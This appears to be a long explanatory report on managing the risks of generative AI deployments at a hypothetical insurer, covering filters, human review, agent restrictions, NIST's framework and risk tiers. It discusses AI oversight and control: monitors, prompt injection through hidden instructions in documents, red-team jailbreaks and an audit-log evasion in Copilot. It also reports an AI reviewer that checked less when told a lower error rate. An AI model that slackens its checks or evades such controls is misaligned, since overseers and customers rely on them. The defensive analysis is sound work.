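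Imperfect reviewers can still catch many more errors together than alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. However, Litvak did not measure false alarms, and pooling every system's findings probably produces many.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. This is a risk for the insurer, whose employees could send a correct, polite refusal that leaves out the appeal deadline. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in judges that checked AI-written clinical notes, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tested made the judges usable. It also notes that Biro's physicians caught only a quarter to a third of omissions, about the same share as for factual errors.

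Adding a third language model would probably do little to catch refusal letters that omit the appeal deadline. A simple rule that holds back any refusal letter without an appeal date would be cheaper, and it would fail in different ways from a language model or the employee.

### Is another layer worth its cost?

False refusals are the most visible drawback of a filter. With the error rates of Wu and colleagues' most balanced filter, the insurer's filter would stop about 2,300 of the 2,600 unsafe drafts, but it would also stop about 14,400 good ones, and employees would soon look for a way around it. At the 0.4% false alarm rate reported for Anthropic's classifier, it would stop only about 390 good drafts. The insurer should measure the false alarm rate on its own ordinary letters before it decides, because that rate cannot be measured on hostile test prompts.

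Complacency is harder to measure. When the filter works, an employee sees about one unsafe draft in 375, compared with one in 38 without it. Someone who reads hundreds of good letters in a row may stop reading carefully.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how a stated error rate affects an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. When told that the error rate was 3%, although it was really 30%, the reviewer made about seven fewer checks per draft. In a related experiment, it caught 32% of faulty drafts when it could make one check and all of them when it could make nine. According to the paper, these results are not direct evidence about people, but they matter to any company that uses one model to check another.

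If employees check drafts less carefully because there is a filter, they can undo the benefit of a weak filter but not of a strong one. Without a filter, employees who miss 20% of the 2,600 unsafe drafts would send 520 of them. With a filter that misses 10%, they can send at most 260, even if they stop reading entirely. With a filter that misses half, 1,300 unsafe drafts reach the employees, and if they miss more than 40% of those, they send more than 520, which leaves the insurer worse off than without the filter.

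More human review can also reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. In its model, reviewers tire as each referral uses up attention, so the second safeguard can be less safe. The result doesn't come from a study of real people, but it fits the decline among Anthropic's testers. According to the *2026 Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft has argued for referring only the more uncertain or higher-impact actions to people.

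How an application presents a decision also matters. hyrax.dev cites Anthropic data showing that Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. People may read plans more carefully because plans are less frequent, or they may find more in them to disagree with. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless.

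For the drafting aid, the insurer could highlight the clauses and sums in each letter that an employee has to verify, and make them easy to correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also suggests rotating people between tasks and not letting anyone approve work if they benefit from its approval. Claims staff who are paid per letter sent, for example, have a reason not to find errors.

Whether these safeguards are worth the money depends on local figures that are not available to look up. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* lists 2,206 proposed measures from 47 frameworks, but not how well they work. The insurer can at least estimate its own costs. If the filter costs 50,000 dollars a year and prevents 300 bad letters, each prevented letter costs about 167 dollars. That is cheap if the letters wrongly deny cover, but expensive if they are only rude.

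### Filtering behaviour or restricting it

For Deployment C, the claims agent, the insurer has to decide whether to put most of its effort into measuring the agent's behaviour and filtering out bad actions, or into restricting what the agent can do. Most experts recommend some of both but disagree about which to rely on more.

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argues for restriction. He notes that engineers can trace the behaviour of traditional software to particular code, but can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or internal settings. Companies are nevertheless giving models access to sensitive data and letting them take important actions. Those companies remain responsible for the results, even if a supplier has given them assurances.

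Nadella therefore wants companies to treat models as insider risks. Any capable insider with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control, so the term does not imply that a model is malicious. Companies already know how to limit the damage by checking identities, restricting privileges, keeping logs and containing problems. Nadella argues that the controls on a model's access and actions must sit outside the model, where it cannot bypass them, and that an authorised person must always be able to stop the model mid-task.

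Nadella still wants continuous testing of the whole system, including failures and unusual cases, and encourages using models to test one another. He objects to relying on such testing alone, because a company could end up with one opaque model watching another. *From Alignment to Access Control* similarly advises against using a model to guard itself. Microsoft sells software for managing identities and permissions, so Nadella has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but his reasoning does not depend on that interest.

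This approach limits the worst case. Suppose the payment system caps the agent's total payouts at 10,000 dollars a day and pays only into bank accounts that customers registered before they made a claim. The insurer then knows the most it can lose through the agent in a day, even if the agent's defect rate is much higher than the tests suggested. A low defect rate doesn't guarantee a limit on losses, because one successful method could work hundreds of times.

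Anthropic has made the opposite case for coding agents, where restrictions get in the way of the work. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks dangerous actions, is safe but takes a lot of work to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new capability. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that auto mode's classifier matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. It adds that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though those who chose to adopt it may differ from those who did not.

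People also switch off controls that annoy them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user's settings approved actions automatically, which some users preferred to answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the requests contained too little detail for the user to make an informed decision.

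How well a restriction works also depends on how well the person writing it anticipates problems. Yang's rules missed more than half of the dangerous actions in an unfamiliar field. In the first 94 valid responses to the experiment on user-written policies, the share of overreach blocked was 25 percentage points lower among people who wrote their own permission rules than among people who approved actions one by one. Professional administrators may write better rules than volunteers, but they can also overlook things.

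The two sides are closer than they first appear. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the classifier, says that auto mode reduces risk but does not eliminate it, and still recommends using the mode in isolated environments. The two sides disagree about how much useful work a company should give up to guard against failures that its tests and filters might miss.

The insurer should start by restricting what the claims agent can do. It can say in advance which payments are unacceptable, ordinary software can enforce the limits, and paying claims requires less freedom than programming. The insurer can then focus filters and human checks on doubtful claims below the limit.

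The website chatbot, by contrast, mainly produces text, so removing its access to the payment system would not stop it from misstating a customer's flood cover. The insurer has to rely more on measurement and filtering, though it can still restrict some answers. Microsoft suggests prewritten responses for certain questions, and the insurer could have the chatbot answer questions about flood cover with the exact wording of the customer's policy and a link to contact an employee. Customers would find this less convenient than a direct answer, but the chatbot would have much less opportunity to invent cover they do not have.

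## What a full risk programme contains

The insurer now has tests, filters, payment limits and employees who check drafts. All of them can fail because of something that happens elsewhere in the company. Suppose the product team rewrites the home policy in March so that flood cover no longer includes basements. Nobody tells the people who run the website chatbot, which keeps quoting the old policy. The automated test still passes because it compares the chatbot's answers with the old document. The filter lets the answers through because they are polite. On the compliance checklist, "Have we tested the chatbot?" is still truthfully marked "yes".

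A risk programme should connect its parts so that someone is responsible for noticing when the home policy changes. A list shows that the chatbot depends on the policy, a named person must be told about any change to it, a rule requires a new test after each change, and a record shows whether the test took place. A test suite produces results, filters act on single answers, and a checklist records that somebody once did a task, but none of these assigns that responsibility.

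### NIST's four functions

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations of any size and sector. It divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers the organisation's rules, roles and habits. Map means working out what an application is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure means testing for those risks or assessing them in other ways, and Manage means deciding what to do about them. NIST intends Govern to inform the other three functions, and wants risk management to continue for as long as a system is in use.

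NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, applies the four functions to generative AI. It describes 12 risks and suggests 212 actions: 58 under govern, 39 under map, 72 under measure and 43 under manage.

Automated safety evaluation belongs to measure, and it depends on map. According to NIST's *Measure*, part of an online playbook for the framework, organisations should begin with the most significant risks that they identified under map, and document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. An insurer that skipped map and went straight to a standard safety evaluation would get a defect rate for hateful answers, which make up part of one of the 12 risks. It would learn nothing about several others that matter more to its business:

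- The false statement about flood cover is what NIST calls confabulation, or confidently stated false content.
- Claims employees who trust the drafting aid too much come under "human-AI configuration".
- Instructions hidden in a receipt are an information security risk.
- Worse advice for customers with foreign names is harmful bias.
- An unannounced change to the bought-in model is a problem in the "value chain", the chain of suppliers behind an application.

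The insurer can deal quickly with some of the other risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and can skip many of the actions. The working group behind the profile concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where digital content came from, for instance with watermarks). Provenance takes up much of the profile but matters little to a company that writes claims letters.

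The profile also has little about agents that take actions, such as Deployment C. Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI, which IMDA updated in May 2026, is more useful here. IMDA asks organisations to limit an agent's tools, data and permissions before they deploy it, and to make specific people accountable for what it does.

NIST is revising the main framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST (2026) listed the revised framework as future work in a March presentation, and the revision was still in progress in August. An updated playbook will follow. In April, NIST also announced on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water.

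The White House's instruction does not mention the four functions, so the insurer can reasonably build on them now. The profile's list of risks is more likely to change, because it includes disinformation and environmental impact. The insurer should keep testing for unequal treatment even if the wording changes, since laws against discrimination do not depend on a voluntary framework.

### The parts in working order

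The table lists the parts of a programme roughly in the order an organisation would set them up. NIST spreads several of them across more than one function, so the second column gives the closest match.

| Part | Function | What it produces | Where the organisation uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Govern | A list of applications, models, data and suppliers | Every other part |
| Named owners | Govern | A person with authority over each application | Approval, incident handling |
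| Impact assessment | Map | A ranked list of possible harms | Testing, choice of controls |
| Supplier checks | Govern | Contract terms and known weaknesses | Impact assessment, incident handling |
| Choice of controls | Manage | Safeguards and a statement of residual risk | Testing, training, approval |
| Testing | Measure | Failure rates and examples of failures | Choice of controls, approval |
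| Approval | Manage | A decision with reasons and conditions | Monitoring |
| Staff training | Map | Employees who can carry out the checks | Human review, incident handling |
| User information | Govern | Warnings and a way to complain | Incident handling |
| Incident handling | Manage | Repairs and new test cases | Impact assessment, testing |
| Records | Govern | Evidence of what people knew and decided | Audit, investigations |
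| Independent audit | Measure | A list of parts that do not work as described | Owners, senior managers |

**Inventory and owners.** The insurer needs an inventory because it cannot assess an application that it has forgotten. NIST suggests that each entry include the underlying model and its version, the origin of the data, known problems and the people who oversee the application. If a developer announces that it will withdraw a model version, the insurer can look up which of its deployments use it. The hard cases are products that nobody bought as AI, such as a payroll package that gained a chatbot in an update. NIST allows exemptions for generative AI embedded in other software but wants the organisation to define them in its policies.

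Each application needs an owner with enough authority to change how people work. For the claims agent, the head of claims is a better choice than the head of IT. Either could switch the agent off, but only the head of claims could put employees back on small claims the same afternoon.

Owners also have to explain the risk to senior managers, who compare it with storms, fraud and lawsuits. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces a draft guide, open for comment until December 7, on expressing technology risks in the same financial and reputational terms as a company's other risks. A board can do much more with "the agent can lose at most 10,000 dollars a day" than with "a defect rate of 4%".

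**Impact assessment.** For each application, the insurer writes down the intended use, the misuse it can foresee, who could suffer harm, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. NIST suggests drawing on public incident reports, past uses of similar systems and feedback from people outside the team. For the website chatbot, the insurer might rank false statements about cover first, worse advice for some groups of customers second and hateful answers third, even though it tested for hateful answers first.

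**Supplier checks** give the insurer facts it cannot discover by itself. NIST suggests reading the developer's documentation and looking the product up in incident databases. It also suggests contracts that assign liability, let the customer evaluate the supplier's processes, require notice of serious incidents and set response times. The insurer should also ask for notice of model changes, because an unannounced update could make all its test results out of date.

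A large developer may refuse to negotiate any of this with a medium-sized insurer, which then has to plan for failures it can't prevent. NIST points out that a fallback may include manual processing. If the model became unavailable the day after a storm, the insurer would need enough employees who still knew how to assess claims without it.

**Choice of controls.** NIST gives four responses to a risk, and the insurer might use all of them. A cap on payments mitigates the claims agent's mistakes. Liability insurance transfers some of the cost of a false answer, although the customer with the wet basement still has no cover. Answering flood questions only with the exact wording of the policy avoids most of the risk of invented cover. The insurer might accept that the chatbot is sometimes curt. It should document the remaining risk, because whoever approves the release accepts it on the company's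 behalf.

**Testing and approval.** Testing covers the controls as well as the application. NIST advises that people who carry out red teaming and similar exercises should not be developing the same model. An engineer who has spent six months on the chatbot is likely to try the questions it was built to answer. NIST also wants the results to reach the people who decide on the release. They can approve it, refuse it or set conditions, such as a limit on the number of users.

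**Training and user information.** NIST recommends keeping tests of people's proficiency separate from tests of the AI. A claims employee can finish a course on AI and still approve a letter that cites an invented exclusion. An insurer can test whether the training worked by planting errors in drafts and checking whether employees catch them, rather than relying on attendance lists.

Customers need to know that they are talking to software, what it cannot do and how to reach a person. NIST suggests testing such instructions on users to see whether they are adequate, and giving users a way to send feedback and seek redress. A complaint may be the first sign that the software is giving customers false information about flood cover.

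**Incident handling.** An incident report should include at least the system, the date, what happened, what harm it did and to whom. NIST also recommends recording near misses, rehearsing the response and setting criteria in advance for switching a system off. For the claims agent, one criterion might be any payment above its limit. An employee working alone on a Sunday could then stop the agent without having to weigh the effects of delaying claims.

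Afterwards the team finds the cause and fixes it. The team should also add the question the chatbot failed on to the fixed set of test prompts, and add the harm to the impact assessment if it was missing. Otherwise the next version of the chatbot could make the same mistake and pass the same tests.

**Records and audit.** Records show what the insurer knew when it made a decision. An auditor compares them with what people do. An auditor who noticed that the home policy changed in March but the chatbot was last tested in January would have found the gap that the tests and filters missed.

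ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023, adds to NIST's framework. It requires internal audits and regular management reviews, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. A certificate helps a buyer judge whether a supplier has a working system for managing AI. It does not show that a particular chatbot answers flood questions correctly, so the buyer still needs the test results.

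### Microsoft's programme

Microsoft's *2026 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, published on September 1, 2026, describes the programme of a company that develops models, sells applications and uses them itself. The programme includes most of the parts in the table, although the insurer could never copy it in full.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Council meets quarterly under the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Its members are vice presidents from engineering, sales and other functions. Below them, leaders in each division put the policies into practice, and "champions" within the product groups help with daily work. The programme's leaders also report to a board committee.

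Microsoft's rules are in its Responsible AI Standard, which it has just rewritten with help from more than 80 employees from over 30 teams. Some requirements apply to every model, platform or application. Others apply only in certain cases, such as agents or chatbots that hold emotional conversations. This lets Microsoft add rules for a new type of product without rewriting the rest.

For the first time, the standard has a chapter on deploying other companies' AI applications. Teams have to study the developer's documentation, assess intended uses and foreseeable misuse, and document the residual risk and their reasons for going ahead. They also need an incident plan and a way to monitor the application. The insurer would find this chapter useful but insufficient, because it buys a model and builds its own applications on it, which gives it some of a developer's duties too.

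Before a release, Microsoft employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software assigns the requirements that apply. The company carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. In the same period it handled more than 450 cases in a stricter review for "sensitive uses", which are those that could affect somebody's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. More than 30% of these cases involved agents or similarly autonomous systems, and nearly 30% involved products built for particular customers.

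One of these cases was Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings. The reviewers and Microsoft's red team identified jailbreaks, hidden instructions, harmful content and inaccuracy as the main risks. The product team built tests for these risks and added controls. Cowork can access only what its user can access, and it needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions already included permission. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

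The order of work follows NIST's functions closely. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks but gives no figures, so a customer can't tell how often an attack still works.

Ask Microsoft is a better model for the insurer's chatbot. This agent answers customers' questions about products, prices and licences on Microsoft's websites. Its team runs automated groundedness and safety evaluations with Foundry's tools, and halts deployment if the results fall short of a set standard, which Microsoft does not publish. The team releases changes in stages and can reverse them. The agent links to its sources and can pass customers to an employee.

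The red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about 50% more than the year before. Ten outside firms helped with general testing, and eight firms and government institutes helped test for severe risks such as biological and cyber weapons. About 99% of employees completed a business conduct course that covers responsible AI, and more than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on how attackers could exploit agents.

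Microsoft has written incident response plans on 13 topics. Its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classified 28% of reported cases as "not a vulnerability" and 13% as harm derived from AI. The insurer should expect similar work on a smaller scale, with somebody reading many complaints to find the few that reveal a fault in the chatbot.

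Nearly all of these figures count activity. In its account of the reviews, Microsoft does not say how many releases they stopped, delayed or changed. The figure of 2,500 could count careful decisions or quickly completed forms.

### Whether programmes reduce harm

No published study appears to measure whether a full risk programme reduces the harm from generative AI applications. The case for such a programme rests on evidence about individual parts, such as filters and red teaming, and on the argument that those parts work badly when nobody connects them. That argument is persuasive, as the example of the home policy suggests, but it does not show how much harm a programme prevents or whether a cheaper one would work as well.

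Such a study would be difficult. Companies with programmes may have been more careful from the start, or may have set them up because they run riskier applications. Incident counts are also misleading, because when a company begins to record near misses, its count will probably rise even if fewer customers come to harm. Surveys of how many companies have an AI policy measure adoption rather than results.

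If the insurer has 20 claims offices, it could learn something from its own rollout by introducing the new procedures in ten of them, chosen at random, and in the others six months later. During those six months, an independent team could read a random sample of letters from all 20 offices and count the harmful errors. Because the team would count errors the same way everywhere, better reporting in the first ten offices would not distort the comparison.

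Without such evidence, critics can argue that risk programmes mostly produce paperwork. NIST's profile gives this argument some support. Of its 58 actions under govern, 21 begin with "establish", and most of these call for a policy, procedure or process. A company could complete all 21 without changing any answer that customers see. Writing these documents also takes time that staff might otherwise spend testing the application. Extensive documentation can reassure managers, or help the company defend itself in court, without helping customers.

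The numbers in the file may also be poor measurements, and a programme does not improve them by collecting, approving and storing them. Microsoft says that its own researchers found significant gaps in the validity of common red teaming measures and of evaluations that use LLM judges, which can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

Defenders can reply that some paperwork prevents or limits harm. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the usual audit log, but a second logging system had recorded the activity. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs for affected customers, found no evidence of harm or confirmed exploitation, and repaired the fault. It could not have investigated this way without the second set of records. Still, outsiders found the problem, which is a reason for any programme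 to make reporting easy for them.

Written assessments can also change a product. When Microsoft reviewed Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, the team noted that users often leave out important details. Someone who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long flight, which would make the question more urgent. The team therefore designed the product to ask follow-up questions. This example comes from Microsoft itself, and a company is unlikely to publish assessments that changed nothing.

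An organisation can find out which kind of programme it has by checking how often its documents lead to a change. NIST suggests measuring the rate at which an organisation carries out the recommendations from its security checks and incidents. The insurer could do the same for impact assessments by counting how many led to a new test or control, or a cancelled feature. If it completed 40 assessments in a year and none changed anything, staff were probably filling in the forms without looking for problems, although the applications might all have been fine.

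### What a small firm can leave out

A travel agency with 12 employees and one website chatbot does not need a council, champions or its own catalogue of risks. NIST accepts that many of its suggested actions will not apply to a given organisation. The agency can ignore the actions meant for companies that train models, and most of the actions on content provenance. It does not need certification unless an important customer insists on it.

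It should keep a short version of the parts that depend on one another. One page can name the chatbot, its supplier, its owner and the five worst things it could plausibly do. The owner reads the supplier's documentation and contract, tries about 50 realistic questions after every change, and knows how to switch the chatbot off. The website gives a phone number, and complaints go to the owner. A shared folder holds the test results, the complaints and a note of each change. Once or twice a year, a colleague who did not set up the chatbot repeats the test and checks whether the page is still accurate. This takes a few days a year and would have caught the insurer's outdated flood policy.

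A small firm can still run a dangerous application. If the agency let its chatbot advise travellers on which medicines to combine, a wrong answer could injure someone as badly as one from a large company's chatbot. The agency would need a pharmacist to review the answers and far more testing than one employee can do, so removing the feature would be its cheapest control.

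## Deciding how much scrutiny a deployment needs

A few days of checking a year may be enough for a travel agency's chatbot, but the insurer has to divide its underwriters' and fraud investigators' time among three quite different deployments.

In principle, extra scrutiny is worth paying for if it costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose a week of expert review costs $6,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would otherwise do $100,000 of damage. If somebody then fixes the fault, the review prevents $10,000 of damage on average, so it is worth doing. A second week would probably prevent less, because the experts would already have found the obvious faults.

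In practice, nobody knows these figures before the review. Customers also bear much of the damage, so an insurer that counts only its own losses will scrutinise its deployments too little. An organisation can assign risk tiers without these figures, using features it can see in advance, such as whether the application can move money.

### What scrutiny consists of

IMDA recommends more rigorous testing where more is at stake, and divides rigour into breadth and depth. A broad test covers many topics, kinds of user and levels of difficulty. In a deep test, testers repeat each prompt, try small variations on it, and look at the worst result as well as the average. Scrutiny also depends on how many results people check, whether the testers are independent of the team that built the application, how senior the approver is, and how often the organisation repeats the work.

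A larger sample helps most when an application reaches many people. Running 300 trials without a failure can't rule out a 1% failure rate. At that rate, a drafting aid that writes 100,000 letters a year would produce 1,000 bad ones, while a tool that an office uses twice a week would produce about one.

More prompts don't help if the testers have misunderstood the policy, but testers who are more independent might. A colleague who did not build the chatbot is somewhat independent. An outside firm is more independent, although the insurer still pays it and it knows less about flood exclusions.

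A senior approver can refuse a release that would save the company money, which a junior product manager may find hard to do. But a chief executive who has to approve all 40 of a company's AI applications probably won't have time to read any of the files properly, so the company should require senior approval for only a few applications.

For organisations that can't afford to repeat a whole test, IMDA suggests running it once and then repeating a smaller set of prompts, such as those that produced borderline answers. This saves money but can miss inconsistent failures. A prompt that fails one time in five has an 80% chance of passing the first run, and if the answer looks fine, the second run will leave it out. The insurer should also repeat a random selection of the prompts that clearly passed.

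### What calls for more scrutiny

The most important factors are how bad a failure could be and whether anyone can undo it. If the claims agent overpays a travel claim by 80 dollars, the insurer can ask for the money back or write it off. But if the chatbot misleads a customer about flood cover, the customer can't go back and buy it after the flood. IMDA gives extra weight to emergencies, abuse and suicide, and wants applications to have a clear way of handling them.

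The number of people affected matters because software repeats its mistakes. A chatbot that misreads an exclusion can mislead everyone who asks about it, while an employee who makes the same mistake misleads only the customers they deal with that week. IMDA also counts harm as more severe when it affects children, elderly people, people with disabilities or people in emotional distress. Insurers often deal with distressed customers, since many people contact them just after a burglary or an accident.

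Autonomy and permissions matter more than how advanced the technology is. In a November 2026 framework for its examiners, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), the US regulator of national banks, suggests that banks may classify AI uses by their potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives them and how closely people oversee them. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

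A low failure rate is less reassuring when people have a reason to attack the system, because they can reuse any attack that works. People have more reason to attack the claims agent than the website chatbot, because tricking the claims agent gets them money rather than just a screenshot to share.

A deployment also needs more scrutiny when its errors are likely to go unnoticed. Customers soon complain if a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours. Claimants complain when the agent pays them too little, but hardly anyone complains about being paid too much, so the insurer would rarely hear about overpayments.

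An organisation could score each factor and add up the scores, but several low scores can then offset a high one that should decide the result on its own. The medicines chatbot might be rated low risk because it has few users, no permissions and no attackers. If the highest score decides instead, almost every public application will be rated high risk, since almost every one scores high on something. A reasonable compromise is to let severity and reversibility set a deployment's minimum tier, and let the other factors raise it.

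### How existing schemes sort deployments

Existing schemes differ in who assigns the tier. This matters because a team that wants to release its application has a reason to choose a low one.

EU legislators have largely decided how much scrutiny a deployment needs. The AI Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, check their own products against the list. They can treat a listed system as not high-risk if it plays only a minor part in a decision, such as preparing material for a person's assessment, and does not profile people. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, test the systems and document them, and deployers must assign competent people to oversee them.

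These duties were to begin in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

The insurer sells home and travel policies, so its three deployments seem to fall outside the insurance category, although a lawyer should check the medical cover in its travel policies. If the insurer relied on the legal classification alone, it would treat its website chatbot as a minor risk, even though a false statement about flood cover could ruin a customer.

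The US government leaves the judgement to each federal agency. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, counts AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as civil rights, safety, or access to housing or insurance. Agencies have to test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that doesn't meet the requirements unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

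Canada relies more on numerical scoring. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department answers a standard questionnaire, and the score places the system in one of four impact levels. These range from Level I, for brief and reversible effects, to Level IV, for permanent and irreversible ones. Peer review starts at Level II. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The department's most senior official must approve a Level III system, and a committee of ministers must approve a Level IV system. This is the clearest of the schemes, because a department knows which requirements come with each score.

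In April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of statistical models. According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance is mainly relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, is not enforceable, and leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects other risk management practices to cover them. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that bankers now have to work out many of the problems themselves.

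The OCC's November framework fills part of the gap, but it is not binding. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may consider factors including reversibility, data sensitivity and the scope of an agent's permissions, and the rigour and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is ("super intelligence" is the OCC's new official term for AI). A bank that classifies its payment agent as low-risk breaks no rule in the framework, but it may have to defend that choice to an examiner. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published similar material for state examiners, with questions, documents and risk tiers.

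Other schemes are voluntary. IMDA suggests testing for a risk if bad output could cause legal or reputational problems, and running a few simple tests even where a risk seems immaterial. A company can easily recognise legal and reputational problems, but looking only for these can miss harm to people who never sue or complain. IMDA partly corrects for this by also listing effects on safety and life opportunities.

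Hall and Atherton (2024), in *Generative AI Risk Management Resources*, match testing methods to risk tiers. Low-risk systems get only model testing, which an organisation can largely automate. Medium-risk systems also get red teaming, and high-risk systems get both, plus structured experiments and feedback from people. This approach is easy to apply and keeps scarce human testers for the systems that need them most. However, automated testing alone is a poor way to find out whether a system was low-risk in the first place. Hall and Atherton warn that such tests can't settle whether a real-world risk is present and often work badly for problems in how people use a system.

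Microsoft has a specialist team for sensitive uses, which provides "hands-on counseling" for high-impact and higher-risk uses, according to *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft describes two further categories: restricted uses, which are subject to specific limits, and unsupported uses. A single feature can prompt a review, as the "memory" feature did in a case described in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*.

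In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The company has reason to review models before staff use. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of one model produced new kinds of failure that the existing evaluations had missed, so the company paused access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

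A staff trial of an insurer's application is a deployment and needs its own tier of scrutiny, even though the application is far less dangerous than a new frontier model. If employees try an AI claims agent on copies of old claims, with no connection to the payment system, little can go wrong. A trial with live claims and real payments needs the same scrutiny as a release.

| Scheme | Who assigns the tier | Main criterion | Consequence |
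|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Legislators, through a list that providers apply | What the system is for | Legal duties for providers and deployers |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The federal agency | Whether the output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Minimum practices, a waiver or an end to use |
| Canada's directive | The department, with a questionnaire | Impact score | Peer review, human decisions and senior approval |
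| OCC framework | The bank, with an examiner who may disagree | Consequences, agency and oversight | A more or less searching examination |
| IMDA starter kit | The organisation | Severity and likelihood | Broader and deeper tests |
| Hall and Atherton | The organisation | Likelihood and impact | More kinds of testing |
| Microsoft sensitive uses | Specialists inside the company | Effects on rights, safety and opportunities | Extra review and advice |
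| OpenAI's reviews | The developer | The stage the model has reached | A review before each move |

### Tiers for the insurer

The insurer could give each tier clear consequences, as the Canadian scheme does, and link it to evaluation methods, as Hall and Atherton do. The minimums below are illustrative.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Main risks | Main risks, unusual cases and known attacks | The same, plus human red teaming and a field test |
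| Test size | 50 prompts, once each | 500 prompts, with important ones repeated | 3,000 prompts, with important ones repeated in several wordings |
| Answers that people read | All the judge's flags | All flags and 200 random passes | All flags and 500 random passes, with experts among the readers |
| Tester | The team that built it | Another team | Another team and an outside specialist |
| Approver | Product owner | Head of department | Executive committee |
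| Full re-test, besides tests after changes | Once a year | Twice a year | Every quarter |

Deployment B, the website chatbot, belongs in the high tier. It has almost no permissions, but a false answer about cover can cost a customer a great deal, often can't be undone, and may stay hidden until the customer needs to claim. No employee reads the answers before they are sent, and thousands of people could receive the same false answer.

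Deployment C, the claims agent, also belongs in the high tier, but for different reasons. A single wrong payment is small and usually recoverable, so severity alone would put the agent in a lower tier. However, it acts without approval, it reads medical receipts, fraudsters have a motive to attack it, and people it overpays will keep quiet. Even with a limit of 10,000 dollars a day on its total payments, it could lose 3.65 million dollars in a year if nobody notices.

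Deployment A, the drafting aid, belongs in the medium tier if employees catch a good share of the errors planted in tests. Until the insurer has run those tests, it should put A in the high tier. A wrongly refused claim is serious, but the customer receives a letter with reasons and can appeal, so the error is easier to notice and correct than one made by the chatbot.

B and C share a tier but shouldn't get the same tests. Most of the expert time on B should go to underwriters who read its answers about cover, and most of the expert time on C should go to fraud investigators and security testers. A tool that suggests titles for staff meeting notes would be in the low tier, where 50 prompts and a brief review by its owner are enough.

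The insurer can also lower an application's tier by making it do less. If the chatbot only gave opening hours and phone numbers, and sent every question about cover to an employee, its tier would fall to low. The insurer would save most of the cost of testing but would have to pay employees to answer the questions.

### Hard cases

"Internal use" can be a misleading reason for a low tier. Only employees use the drafting aid, but its letters go to customers. IMDA makes a similar point about a diagnosis tool that doctors use, since patients bear the consequences. The drafting aid also reads claim files full of documents from outsiders, any of which could contain hidden instructions. IMDA suggests that hostile prompts may be less of a concern for a medical chatbot because it is internal, but that reasoning would be wrong for the drafting aid. The insurer therefore needs to ask where an application's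 inputs come from and who will eventually read its output, including customers who receive a pasted summary meant for colleagues.

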